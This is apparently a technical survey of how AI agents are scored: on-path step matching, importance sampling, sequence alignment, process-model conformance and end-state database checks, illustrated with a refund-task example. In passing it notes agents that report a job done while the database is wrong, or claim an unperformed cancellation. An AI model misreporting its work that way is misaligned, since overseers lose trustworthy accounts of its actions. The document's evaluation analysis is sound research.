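Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, takes a different approach. It leaves each recording as it is and changes how much it counts. Suppose an evaluator has many recorded runs by a demonstrator whose choices follow a policy μ, and knows the result *R* of each run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The evaluator wants to know how often an agent with policy π would succeed. If the agent would produce a certain run twice as often as the demonstrator, that run should count twice. Its weight is therefore

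w = [π(a′₁ | h′₁) / μ(a′₁ | h′₁)] × … × [π(a′_T | h′_T) / μ(a′_T | h′_T)].

The environment's randomness cancels out because it affects both policies in the same way. The average of *w* × *R* is then an unbiased estimate of the agent's live success rate, provided that the demonstrator had some chance of doing everything the agent might do. In principle, this lets an evaluator estimate the live success rate without running the agent live.

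In practice, the weights become useless over long runs because they are products of many factors. Suppose every step offers two actions, the demonstrator picks each half the time, and the agent picks one of them 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by either 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight is 1 for a run of any length, but after 50 steps a typical run has a weight of about 0.000014, and the average depends on a few extremely rare runs with enormous weights. Unless the evaluator has recorded one of these runs, the estimate will be close to zero. As a rule of thumb, it takes as many recordings as the average of *w*², here 1.36ᵀ, to get as much information as one live run provides. That is about 22 recordings for a ten-step task and nearly five million for a 50-step task.

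Reference trajectories are even less suitable than this example suggests. There is often only one per task, and nobody knows how likely a human annotator was to act differently. If evaluators have kept only the successful runs, the calculation also lacks the failures it needs. And if the agent always does the same thing in a given situation, a single mismatch makes a recording's weight zero, so only recordings the agent would reproduce from start to finish still count. Whole-task match already counts those.

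Similar ratios do work in training, where Lu and colleagues use them to compare a model with a slightly earlier version of itself. Each ratio covers one token instead of a whole run, and the training rule limits the effect of ratios far from 1.

### Does the score predict live success?

Wang and colleagues report a clear positive relation between exact match on AgentNetBench and success on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, when agents have at most 15 steps. Their results include both scores for five models:

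| Model | Steps matched on AgentNetBench | Live success within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns. But there are only five models, and most of the relation comes from the gap between two general-purpose models that hardly ever succeed and three trained to use computers. Among those three, the on-path score predicts live success less well. OpenCUA-7B matches more steps than OpenAI's agent but succeeds slightly less often. At 15 steps, the difference in live success is no larger than the variation between OpenCUA-7B's own runs. At 100 steps, the difference is clear, with 31.4% for OpenAI's agent and 26.6% for OpenCUA-7B.

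Wang and colleagues expected the relation to hold mainly for short budgets, because an agent with more steps has time to recover from its mistakes. Their breakdown by type of action suggests another reason why step scores may not predict live success. OpenAI's agent correctly recognised the end of the task 80.0% of the time, and OpenCUA-7B 44.3%. Ending the task accounts for less than a tenth of the recorded actions, so it has little effect on the average score, but an agent that stops too early in a live run fails however well it performed the other steps.

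Live success also rises very steeply with the on-path score. Between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and OpenAI's agent, the on-path score rises by 6.1 points and live success becomes six times as high. Wang and colleagues describe the curve as a power law, which is the shape one would expect if every step had to be right, since the success rate would then be the step score raised to the power of the number of steps. But OpenCUA-32B succeeded more often than this formula predicts. An agent that matches 79.1% of steps would match all of a 15-step task about 3% of the time, and all of a seven-step task, about the length of OpenCUA-32B's successful runs, 19% of the time. OpenCUA-32B succeeded on 29.7% of the live tasks. The comparison is loose because the live tasks are not the recorded ones, but it suggests that agents often succeed by other routes or after a mistake.

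Lu and colleagues report a much closer relation between SOP and live success. They measure it with R², the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit to the models' scores accounts for. With AndroidWorld as the live test, R² was 0.934 for SOP. It was 0.470 for ordinary on-path scores on AndroidControl-High, a set of recorded phone tasks in which the agent has only the overall goal, and 0.398 for those on GUI Odyssey, whose recorded tasks often involve several apps.

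Some of the individual results support them:

| Model | Steps matched on AndroidControl-High | SOP progress | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 52.7% | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| The same after ordinary on-path training | 59.0% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2% | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | – | 17.8% | 31.5% |

AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B match almost the same share of steps, but UI-S1-7B completes twice as many live tasks, and SOP correctly scores it higher. The second row shows a risk of using on-path scores as a target. Reinforcement learning on the reference histories raised the model's step score by 6.3 points but its live success by only 0.8 points, or about one task out of 116.

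The figure of 0.934 is harder to accept. Lu and colleagues' main results contain eleven entries with both SOP and AndroidWorld scores, and a straight line through all eleven gives an R² of only 0.57. The published figure seems to rest on a narrower selection. Qwen2.5VL-32B, for example, fits the line badly because its SOP score is close to the untrained 7B model's but its live success is much higher. For the nine entries that also have a score on AndroidControl-High, R² is 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for the ordinary score. SOP is still the better predictor, but its advantage is much smaller than in the published figures.

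These eleven are not independent either. Six are versions of Qwen2.5VL-7B, and two of those are the same untrained model with different prompts. Lu and colleagues trained another two with a method very similar to the SOP test, partly on recordings from the same collection. Such models could do well on SOP for reasons that wouldn't apply to other developers' agents.

The evidence for SOEval rests on six models. Qu and colleagues found that SOEval's exact match had an R² of 0.62 with AndroidWorld, compared with 0.48 for ordinary exact match. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is 1 when the two orders are identical, was 0.77 for SOEval and 0.66 for the ordinary score.

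The whole difference in rank correlation between SOEval and the ordinary score comes from one pair of models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completes 13% of the live tasks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completes 52%, but the ordinary score ranks the weaker model higher, at 56.7% to 54.5%. SOEval ranks them correctly, with 55.9% for the weaker and 57.7% for the stronger. However, another table in the same paper gives the stronger model's SOEval score as 54.8%. With that figure, SOEval also ranks the pair wrongly, its rank correlation falls to 0.66, the same as the ordinary score's, and its R² falls to 0.54. Even with the higher figure, SOEval's advantage in R² depends on including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model. Without it, R² is 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for the ordinary score. The evidence that SOEval predicts live success better is therefore very weak, although it may still be a fairer way to question an agent.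 Qu and colleagues describe it as an approximation and not a substitute for live tests.

Experiments by Qu and colleagues suggest one reason a model that does well live can score low on the reference path. Models that reason before acting tend to spread their answers over more actions, so their first answer matches the reference less often. When the researchers allowed eight attempts at a step, reasoning became an advantage. A live run doesn't allow eight attempts at every step, but it often lets an agent try something else after an action fails.

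Zheng and colleagues found the clearest disagreement between the two kinds of test. They tested agents on Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 websites, and ran the same agents live on 90 tasks, where a person judged whether each run succeeded. FLAN-T5-XL was a small model they trained on Mind2Web recordings. GPT-4 worked from the text of the page. SeeAct, their own agent, used a version of GPT-4 that could also see the screen. In the last row, a person worked out which button SeeAct meant.

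| Agent | Steps matched, across three test sets | Tasks matched in full | Live successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 39–54% | 4 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| GPT-4 | 27–32% | 1 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| SeeAct | 32–40% | 3 of 90 | 34 of 90 |
| SeeAct with human help | 62–65% | 12 of 90 | 46 of 90 |

FLAN-T5-XL matched more steps than SeeAct on all three test sets, yet SeeAct completed more than four times as many live tasks. Allowing one mismatch per task doesn't correct the order, since FLAN-T5-XL then passes 24.4% of the tasks and SeeAct 12.2%. This reversal is much more convincing than the more familiar one between FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4, which depends on a difference of three tasks in one column and four in the other.

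Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a task often has several workable plans and the recording contains only one. FLAN-T5-XL had probably also learned the habits of the people who made the recordings, which would help it only on their path. These models are now several generations old, but the same thing could happen whenever an evaluator compares an agent trained on a set of recordings with one that wasn't.

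Other published pairs of scores are less useful than they look. Zeng and colleagues tested one version of UItron on recordings and another, which had received further reinforcement learning, live. Any difference between the offline and live results could come from the extra training. The live scores for Chinese apps are also averages of several vision-language models' assessments of the whole run, so errors in those assessments could affect the comparison.

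On this evidence, on-path scores can distinguish agents that rarely succeed from agents that often do. They are much less reliable for choosing between two competent agents, especially if the developers trained them differently. No agent in the comparisons by Wang, Lu, Qu and Zheng and their colleagues completed more than 67% of its live tasks, so there is little evidence here about agents that nearly always succeed.

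### Errors in both directions

In Zheng and colleagues' results, all four agents completed more tasks live than they matched in full on the recordings, and SeeAct completed eleven times as many. These results suggest that on-path scores are too low. If this were always so, a good score would be a safe minimum for live success.

Household robots show the opposite. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied robots that decide how to help without waiting for an instruction. Researchers had usually tested such robots against recorded routines or a simulated person who behaves the same way whatever the robot does. Suppose a robot predicts that someone will put the milk away and does it a few minutes too early. The person in the recording carries on with breakfast and the prediction turns out to be correct, but a real person would have to get up and fetch the milk again.

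Patel and Chernova therefore compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it. Let Δ*V* be the change in the value of the goals that the person achieves, and Δ*C* the change in the total effort. The robot's net benefit is

ΔV − ΔC,

which is negative if the robot causes more work than it saves. To estimate it, they built a live simulation in which a language model plays the person and reacts to the robot. Leading methods from earlier research did far worse in this simulation than their offline scores had suggested, and some of them added more work than they saved.

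The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because a language model may not react as a real person would and because Patel and Chernova also propose their own method, which does well in their simulation. But the cause of the drop doesn't depend on either of these. An offline test leaves out the harm that a badly timed action does, because a recorded person can't be inconvenienced.

The two cases differ in how many routes lead to success and in how much harm a mistake does. Many of the web tasks allowed several routes, and an agent could often go back after a wrong click, so scoring agents against one recorded route understated what they could do. In the household, a wrong action created new work for somebody. In Ross and colleagues' bound, *u* is how much worse one wrong action makes the outcome, and it was small for the web tasks and larger in the household. Without knowing how many routes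 succeed or how much harm a mistake does, an evaluator can't tell whether an on-path score is too high or too low.

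## The case for aligning whole sequences

On-path scoring avoids spoiled comparisons by keeping the agent on the recorded path. Evaluators who prefer sequence alignment let the agent run freely and match its steps to the recording afterwards. They argue that the agent's route contains information that its final result lacks, and that position-by-position comparison loses this information only because it pairs steps by number. If the evaluator first works out which steps correspond, an early extra search should no longer ruin every later comparison.

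*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that fixed the same issue in pytest, a Python testing tool. One took 10 steps with no failed actions, while the other took 49 and repeatedly had to recover from failed actions. Both pass if only the finished code is tested. There is also some evidence that the route is related to correctness. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) aligned four models' solutions to mathematics problems with the reasoning of a stronger model. For all four, correct solutions tended to score higher than incorrect ones. The difference was statistically clear, but that doesn't mean the score could identify an individual wrong solution.

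Whether better pairing is enough to repair the comparison is harder to settle.

### Three ways to pair the steps

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one sequence into another, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one action. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* actions of the reference and the first *j* actions of the agent. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

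D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + m },

where *m* is 0 if reference action *i* and agent action *j* are the same, and 1 if they differ. In the first term the agent has omitted a reference action, in the second it has added one of its own, and in the third the two actions stand opposite each other. A program fills in a table of these values, and the last cell holds the distance. Two runs of 500 steps need 250,000 cells, which is very little work for a computer.

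The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of actions that occurs in both runs in the same order, whatever comes in between. Its length follows a similar rule, starting from 0:

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if the two actions are the same, and max{ L(i − 1, j), L(i, j − 1) } if they differ.

Dynamic time warping (DTW), which researchers have long used in speech processing, lets one step pair with several. This is useful for comparing a word spoken slowly with the same word spoken quickly. Every step must pair with something, the first with the first and the last with the last, and the pairs must stay in order. If δ(i, j) is the distance between reference step *i* and agent step *j*, the lowest total is

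C(i, j) = δ(i, j) + min{ C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1), C(i − 1, j − 1) },

with C(0, 0) = 0 and every other cell on the border infinite.

Suppose an agent scrolls three times where the demonstrator scrolled once. The edit distance is 2, the LCS stays the same, and the DTW total is 0 because all three scrolls pair with the demonstrator's single scroll. Ignoring the extra scrolls is reasonable, but an agent that issues the same refund twice in a row also gets a DTW total of 0 and a full LCS. Edit distance counts the second refund as only one change, the same as an unnecessary search.

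All three methods penalise a changed order. An agent that checks the refund policy after paying the refund loses marks under each of them.

### The refund runs, aligned

To compare runs of different lengths, an evaluator can divide the edit distance by the length of the longer run, as *CostBench* (2025) does. The result is 0 for identical runs and at most 1. The four refund runs then look like this:

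| | Run 1: extra search | Run 2: wrong order | Run 3: shortcut | Run 4: no policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches by position | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Divided by the longer length | 0.11 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Aligning the whole sequences treats the extra search in Run 1 as a single insertion, so the seven actions that position-by-position comparison had put out of step all count as matches again. The run that issued the wrong refund also no longer ranks first.

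But the wrong refund in Run 2 and the valid shortcut in Run 3 now have the same score, because replacing three actions counts the same as leaving out three. Run 4, which lacks the policy check, scores almost as well as Run 1. The small difference comes only from dividing by 8 instead of 9.

Changing the algorithm doesn't help. If δ is 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones, DTW gives the same totals as edit distance (1, 3, 3 and 1). Changing the weight of a replacement separates Runs 2 and 3, but the weight the evaluator chooses determines which run is closer to the reference. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses an edit distance as one part of a training reward, and counts a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments as half a change. With that weight, Run 2 has a distance of 1.5 and Run 3 still has a distance of 3, so the wrong refund is scored as twice as close to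 the reference as the valid shortcut. If the evaluator forbids replacements, each wrong action counts as one omission and one addition. Run 2 then has a distance of 6, and the valid shortcut is closer.

None of these alignment penalties depends on what the action did. Opening order A by mistake gets the same penalty as refunding it by mistake, although only the refund moves money.

### When a later match means something

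Alignment can pair two identical actions that the agents took in different situations, which was the original objection to comparing steps after a divergence. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose that both runs start in the same state, and that the same action taken in the same state always has the same result. Suppose also that wherever the runs differ between two matches, the two stretches would lead from any shared state to the same next state. Then the environment is in the same state when each agent takes a matched action. The proof proceeds from one match to the next, since two runs that are in the same state and take the same action reach the same next state.

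In Run 1, the search changes nothing, so the condition holds and all eight matches are sound. In Run 2, refund(A) and refund(B) leave the company's accounts in different states. The condition fails at that point, but the LCS still counts the two matches that follow.

The condition also holds in Run 4, because the missing policy check would have read information without changing the environment. All seven matches compare identical states of the environment, yet the agent paid without knowing whether it was allowed to. A state in this theorem doesn't include what the agent knows, so a run can meet the condition and still break a rule. An evaluator also has to look at the environment to verify the condition, because two lists of actions aren't enough.

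Li and colleagues' experiments concern training, but they bear on how useful the later matches are. A teacher model graded each step of a student model's failed runs while looking at a successful run of the same task, and the researchers varied how they chose the successful run. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a student with 3 billion parameters then completed this share of tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

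| How the researchers chose the successful run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No successful run shown | 78.4% |
| At random | 70.9% |
| Longest identical opening | 74.6% |
| Smallest edit distance | 70.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 85.8% |

Counting matches after the first difference worked better than stopping there, which suggests that the later matches contain information. But edit distance also counts later matches, and it did no better than a random choice, so the result supports LCS more than alignment in general. The effect varied with the student model, and a random reference did no harm to one with 7 billion parameters.

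A successful run is evidently not necessarily a good standard for judging another. The teacher found two or more different successful routes for 33% of the ALFWorld training tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The figure was 82.8% for an airline customer-service benchmark. An agent that follows one of these routes perfectly will still be some distance from the others.

### Where distance has a meaning

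Alignment works best when the evaluator can measure how far apart two steps are. Researchers who train robots to follow spoken or written directions through a building can do this, because each step of a trajectory is a place.

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, built two scores on it. They start with the DTW total for a reference path *R* and the robot's path *Q*, with δ as the shortest distance between two places along the routes a robot can take. A longer reference gives a larger total, so they divide by |R|, the number of points in the reference. They also divide by d_th, the distance from the goal at which a robot counts as having arrived, which removes the unit. Finally, they take the negative exponential, so that a perfect match scores 1 and worse ones approach 0. This is normalised dynamic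 time warping:

nDTW(R, Q) = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (|R| × d_th) ).

Success-weighted dynamic time warping, SDTW, equals nDTW if the robot stopped within d_th of the goal, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if the reference has ten points and the threshold is three metres, a robot that stays one metre to the side of the path throughout has a total distance of 10 metres and an nDTW of exp(−10/30), or 0.72. A robot that stays three metres to the side scores 0.37. An edit distance that compares exact positions would give both robots the same score, because it would count every point as wrong.

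One earlier navigation score measured how well the robot covered the reference path, but not whether it did so in the right order. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of an instruction to fetch a newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that visits the bedroom first passes through all the right places but can't deliver the newspaper.

To test the new scores, the researchers generated random maps and asked nine people to rank sets of five paths by which they would prefer from a robot told to follow a given path. On 162 of the 505 sets, nDTW agreed with the human ranking better than the order-free coverage score did, and on 46 it agreed less well. SDTW agreed better than a score based on edit distance on 213 sets and less well on 26. These margins are clear, but people were judging how well a robot had followed a path, so scores based only on the destination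 were bound to do badly. No path in the study led to any harm or benefit. The ratings therefore support nDTW as a measure of how closely one path resembles another, but they don't show that it measures whether the robot acted well.

Their training results also support this. On a set of deliberately roundabout routes, robots rewarded for nDTW followed the reference more closely than robots rewarded for approaching the goal, scoring 30.4% against 26.9%. The two groups reached the goal about equally often, at 28.5% and 28.7% respectively.

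Both scores are still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the field's standard measures and gives three metres as the usual threshold.

Distance on a map is useful for judging a robot because a robot two metres off its path can usually return by travelling about two metres. Tool calls have no comparable measure. refund(A) and refund(B) differ by one letter, but one of them pays out money for the wrong order. find_customer and get_order(B) look nothing alike, but either was a good first call in Run 3. A wrong call may also be impossible to undo, however similar it looks to the right one.

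Ilharco and colleagues say that their method, nDTW, applies to other tasks given a distance between steps. *STeCa* (2025) applies it to language-model agents, whose actions are text. *M^3-Bench* (2025) tries to supply such a distance for tool calls. It pairs calls only if they use the same tool, measures how similar their arguments are, and ignores the step at which they occurred. An agent that gets a call wrong and later corrects it can therefore still get credit for the match. This handles differences of wording well, but similar arguments don't always have similar effects. For example, two account numbers that differ by one digit refer to different accounts.

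### What the matching modes let through

Most developers use something simpler than a distance. The evaluation tools that come with agent software usually report only whether a run passes, and the developer chooses how strict the comparison is. The comparison modes below combine overlapping definitions from LangChain, Google Cloud and ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, which use different names for them.

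| Mode | A run passes if it contains | Refund runs that pass | An unwanted run that also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or exact | the reference calls in order and nothing else | None | – |
| In-order | all reference calls in order, with extras allowed | Run 1 | All the right steps, then a refund of order A as well |
| Any-order or superset | all reference calls in any order, with extras allowed | Run 1 | A policy check made after the refund |
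| Unordered | the reference calls in any order and nothing else | None | A policy check made after the refund |
| Subset | no calls except those in the reference | Runs 3 and 4 | A run with no calls at all |

No mode accepts both good runs and rejects both bad ones. The modes that allow extra calls reject the shortcut. The mode that allows omissions accepts the shortcut, but it also accepts the run that skipped the policy check, because an omitted call looks the same in the list whether or not it mattered.

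These results apply when the tool compares arguments, as LangChain does by default. Developers can relax this comparison, and if they compare only tool names, Run 2 passes even in strict mode.

In-order matching is equivalent to checking whether the longest common subsequence (LCS) is as long as the reference. According to *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), the phone benchmark AndroidArena adopted this test because exact matching counted agents as failing if they explored before acting. In-order matching allows such exploration, but it also allows any other actions between the required steps.

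Google Cloud also offers two scores that separate additions from omissions. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that appear in the agent's run. Run 2 has 62.5% on both. Run 3 has the same recall but a precision of 100%, so precision distinguishes the wrong refund from the shortcut. Unfortunately, Run 4 also has a precision of 100%, and its recall of 87.5% is higher than Run 3's.

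The matching mode should therefore depend on what could go wrong. ADK recommends exact matching where a small deviation could change the outcome, in-order matching where certain key calls must follow one another, and any-order matching for cases such as five searches on the same subject. It scores each turn of a conversation 0 or 1 and averages the scores. Under exact matching, a harmless extra call and a disastrous one therefore have the same effect, and either would lower the score for a four-turn conversation from 1 to 0.75.

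Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* gives a language model the developer's written criteria, along with tools for exact, in-order and any-order matching that the model may use. The model can then accept a difference that matching alone would penalise, if the criteria allow it. But one of the sample criteria gives 0 to any run with a missing step, so the shortcut would fail again.

### Aligning with a model of many routes

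A standard that included every acceptable route would be better than one recorded run. Process mining, a field that compares records of how organisations work with models of how they should work, has a method for this. Its models are often Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the progress of a process and each permitted action moves them.

Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, describe how to compare a run with such a model. Both advance from start to finish, and at each point one of three things happens:

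- In a synchronous move, the run and the model advance by the same action.
- In a log move, only the run advances, because it contains an action that the chosen route lacks.
- In a model move, only the model advances, because the route requires an action that the run lacks.

Synchronous moves carry no penalty, and other moves carry one that can vary by action. The best alignment has the lowest total penalty across all the routes the model permits. The program therefore finds the permitted route closest to what the agent did and measures the remaining difference.

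For the refund task, suppose the model makes finding the customer, listing the orders and fetching the payment details optional, but requires the other five steps in order. If every log or model move carries a penalty of 1, the total is 0 for Run 3, 1 each for Runs 1 and 4, and 5 for Run 2. The shortcut finally scores clearly better than the wrong refund. If we then remove the penalty for extra look-ups and raise it to 10 for a skipped policy check or an unrequested refund, the totals become 0 for Runs 1 and 3, 10 for Run 4 and 12 for Run 2, which matches how a sensible manager would judge them.

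The improvement came from the process model and the penalties, though, not from a better alignment method. Someone had to know that listing the orders was optional and checking the policy was required. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) states that all techniques in this field need a process model as well as a record of what happened. A company may already have such a model for its refund desk, but few people could write one for fixing an unfamiliar software bug.

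A model can also be too permissive, since one that allows every action at every point fits every run perfectly. Process miners therefore calculate two figures, fitness and precision, which Lee and colleagues adapted to compare models' reasoning. Fitness is 1 minus the alignment cost divided by the worst possible cost. Precision falls when the model allows many actions that never appear in the record. Lee and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of actions observed at each step of the record by the number the model allows there, then averaging the results.

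Permitting many routes also makes the calculation much harder. Comparing two fixed sequences takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. If twenty actions may happen in any order, the model has about a million combinations of finished and unfinished actions. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that finding the best alignment is PSPACE-complete for safe Petri nets, a broad class in which no place ever holds more than one token. For several simpler classes, including process models without loops, it is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem becomes tractable if the number of tokens stays fixed and each action moves only one of them, so nothing branches into parallel work. The refund model above meets these conditions.

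Lee and colleagues build each process model from a single solution and sort reasoning steps into only twenty types. This makes the calculation fast, but it loses most of the advantage of a model that covers many routes to a solution.

### TraceProbe and 2,500 coding runs

Coding agents seldom have a process model to follow, so Shu and colleagues returned to comparing pairs of runs. Their system, TraceProbe, translates each agent's log into nine types of action: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigating, fetching and reasoning. It labels each action with its observable effect, such as whether it failed or a later edit undid it. It then aligns the two runs by LCS.

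Two actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. A file's target is its path within the project, so reading the same file from two different working folders counts as a match. A failed edit doesn't match a successful one. These rules partly address a weakness of plain tool-call matching, because a match depends partly on what happened and not just on what the agent asked for.

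TraceProbe groups the unmatched or reordered actions into continuous stretches and rates how well the two runs agree on which files the agent worked on, how stable its edits were, and how it finished. It assigns these ratings using fixed thresholds and no language model.

Shu and colleagues applied it to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with five combinations of agent program and model, for a total of 2,500 runs. Two of the comparisons kept the model the same and changed the program. One ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, and the other ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a run departed from a successful reference. For each model, the first row includes both successful and failed runs, and the second compares a failed run with a successful one on the same task.

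| Comparison | Files | Edits | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, not limited to failures | 93.0% | 31.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4, failed runs | 95.0% | 37.6% | 57.4% |
| Opus 4.6, not limited to failures | 18.6% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| Opus 4.6, failed runs | 38.5% | 15.4% | 38.5% |

With GPT-5.4, working on different files is almost useless as a warning, because it happens in nearly every comparison. With Opus 4.6, working on different files is about twice as common among failures, and an unusual finish is nearly three times as common. The failure rows cover only 101 and 52 tasks, and runs were selected differently for different rows, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But an overseer clearly can't use one threshold for both models.

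Shu and colleagues similarly consider files too coarse to separate success from failure, so they also checked whether the failed run reached the functions (named blocks of code) that the official fix changed. Where it didn't, the first such difference typically came about 20 steps before the run ended. That leaves time to intervene, although the difference may not have caused the failure.

They also looked for warning signs that can be found in a single run, without a reference. The most consistent was a series of at least ten searches or file reads without an edit or a test. It appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Much of that gap may reflect task difficulty, since the pattern appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% of runs on hard ones.

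To test how much the ratings depend on the choice of reference, the researchers replaced the Codex reference run with the shortest successful run available on 435 tasks. This changed the rating for files in 0.69% of comparisons, the rating for how the agent finished in 8.7%, and the rating for the stability of its edits in 22.1%.

Shu and colleagues conclude that the evidence about files hardly depends on the reference. This probably overstates its stability, because 93% of comparisons already show a departure, which leaves the rating little room to change. The result for edits is more worrying, because in more than a fifth of comparisons the same run received a different rating when the evaluator compared it with a different successful run. An evaluator with several successful runs can measure this effect by repeating the alignment against each of them, but one with a single recording cannot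 tell which ratings would change with a different reference.

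## The case for judging end states and milestones

Evaluators who judge end states don't have to choose which successful run to use as the reference, because they don't compare the steps agents take. They argue that a customer who asks for a refund on order B wants the money back, and that any series of steps that refunds it is as good as the recorded one.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, put this view in a simple form. Let S_G be the set of final states that would satisfy the task, and let s_H be the state in which the agent leaves the environment. The agent succeeds if

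s_H ∈ S_G.

The condition contains no actions, so an agent can't lose marks because its history at step 5 differs from the demonstrator's. But the evaluator has to decide which states belong in S_G and write a program that recognises them.

### Answers, tests and databases

An outcome check examines what the agent hands over, such as an answer or a software fix, while a state check examines the environment, such as a company's order database. The two can give different results, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checkers automatically, therefore gives the state priority. If comparing the environment before and after the run can show whether a requirement was met, nothing in the agent's messages can override that result.

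Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks, provides some evidence for checking the end state. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their most prominent fault. On average, in 10.3% of failed runs, the agent had successfully changed a record but left the database in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that it had done the job.

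Some required actions, such as telling a customer how much a refund will be, leave no record in a database, so evaluators need an outcome check as well.

### From a reference sequence to a target database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, combined the two kinds of check in 165 tasks for customer-service agents at a simulated shop and airline. A language model plays the customer. The benchmark does use a reference sequence, but only to work out what the database should look like at the end:

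1. The author of a task writes instructions for the simulated customer and lists the calls that should change the database.
2. Those calls, applied to the starting database, produce the target database.
3. The agent starts from the same database, talks to the customer and uses whatever tools it likes.
4. When the conversation ends, the evaluator compares the agent's database with the target.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only one of these, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The reference sequence is a single call that returns the bottle. The agent may look up as many products and orders as it likes, because reading changes nothing. It passes if the return is the only change in the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The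 score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0.

τ-bench compares end states, so an agent that makes a wrong change and reverses it completely can still pass. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), whose paper *TOOLSANDBOX* introduces a rival benchmark, incorrectly object that τ-bench requires the agent to match one predetermined sequence and leaves no room for correcting errors. The objection is fairer in practice, because the simulated shop lets customers modify or return each order only once, so many wrong changes are irreversible.

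A single target also requires every task to have exactly one right ending. If Mei had no stated preference, the simulated customer might choose the return in one conversation and the exchange in another, and an agent that did what the customer asked would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions until they found no such ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. Even so, *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that later reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks, which a corrected version of the benchmark fixes.

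### Comparing databases field by field

Thinkingbox also compares the final database with a single target, but it reports each field that differs. A difference can be a wrong value, a missing change or an extra one, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to someone else's record. For the refund example, the comparison might look like this, with differences from the target in bold:

| Field | Before the run | Target | After Runs 1, 3 and 4 | After Run 2 |
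|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, status | paid | paid | paid | **refunded** |
| Order B, status | paid | refunded | refunded | **paid** |
| Ticket, status | open | closed | closed | closed |

Runs 1, 3 and 4 pass, and Run 2 fails. Neither the extra search in Run 1 nor the shortcut in Run 3 affects the result. Run 4 passes although the agent never read the refund policy, because reading a policy doesn't change these records. Run 2 fails even though the agent closed the ticket, a step that earned credit under position-by-position comparison. Thinkingbox multiplies the results of all its checks, each 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the product 0.

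In 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks cover only the database and the changes made to it. An agent could make the right refund, tell the customer that the company had refused it, and pass. In the other 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message. Li and colleagues left most messages unchecked to keep the score free of a model's judgement. They also excluded workflows with several defensible endings, so Thinkingbox provides little evidence about tasks in which the agent has to choose between reasonable results.

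A comparison of states can give a graded score instead of a pass or a fail. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services for *CLAWSBENCH*, which compares the services' databases before and after each run. It scores ordinary tasks from 0 to 1, counting 0.8 or more as success, and tasks that test for harmful actions from −1 to 1. On the harmful-action tasks, an agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that forwards confidential data or deletes protected emails can score below 0. On this scale, Run 2 in the refund example could score lower than a run that left the customer's request unanswered.

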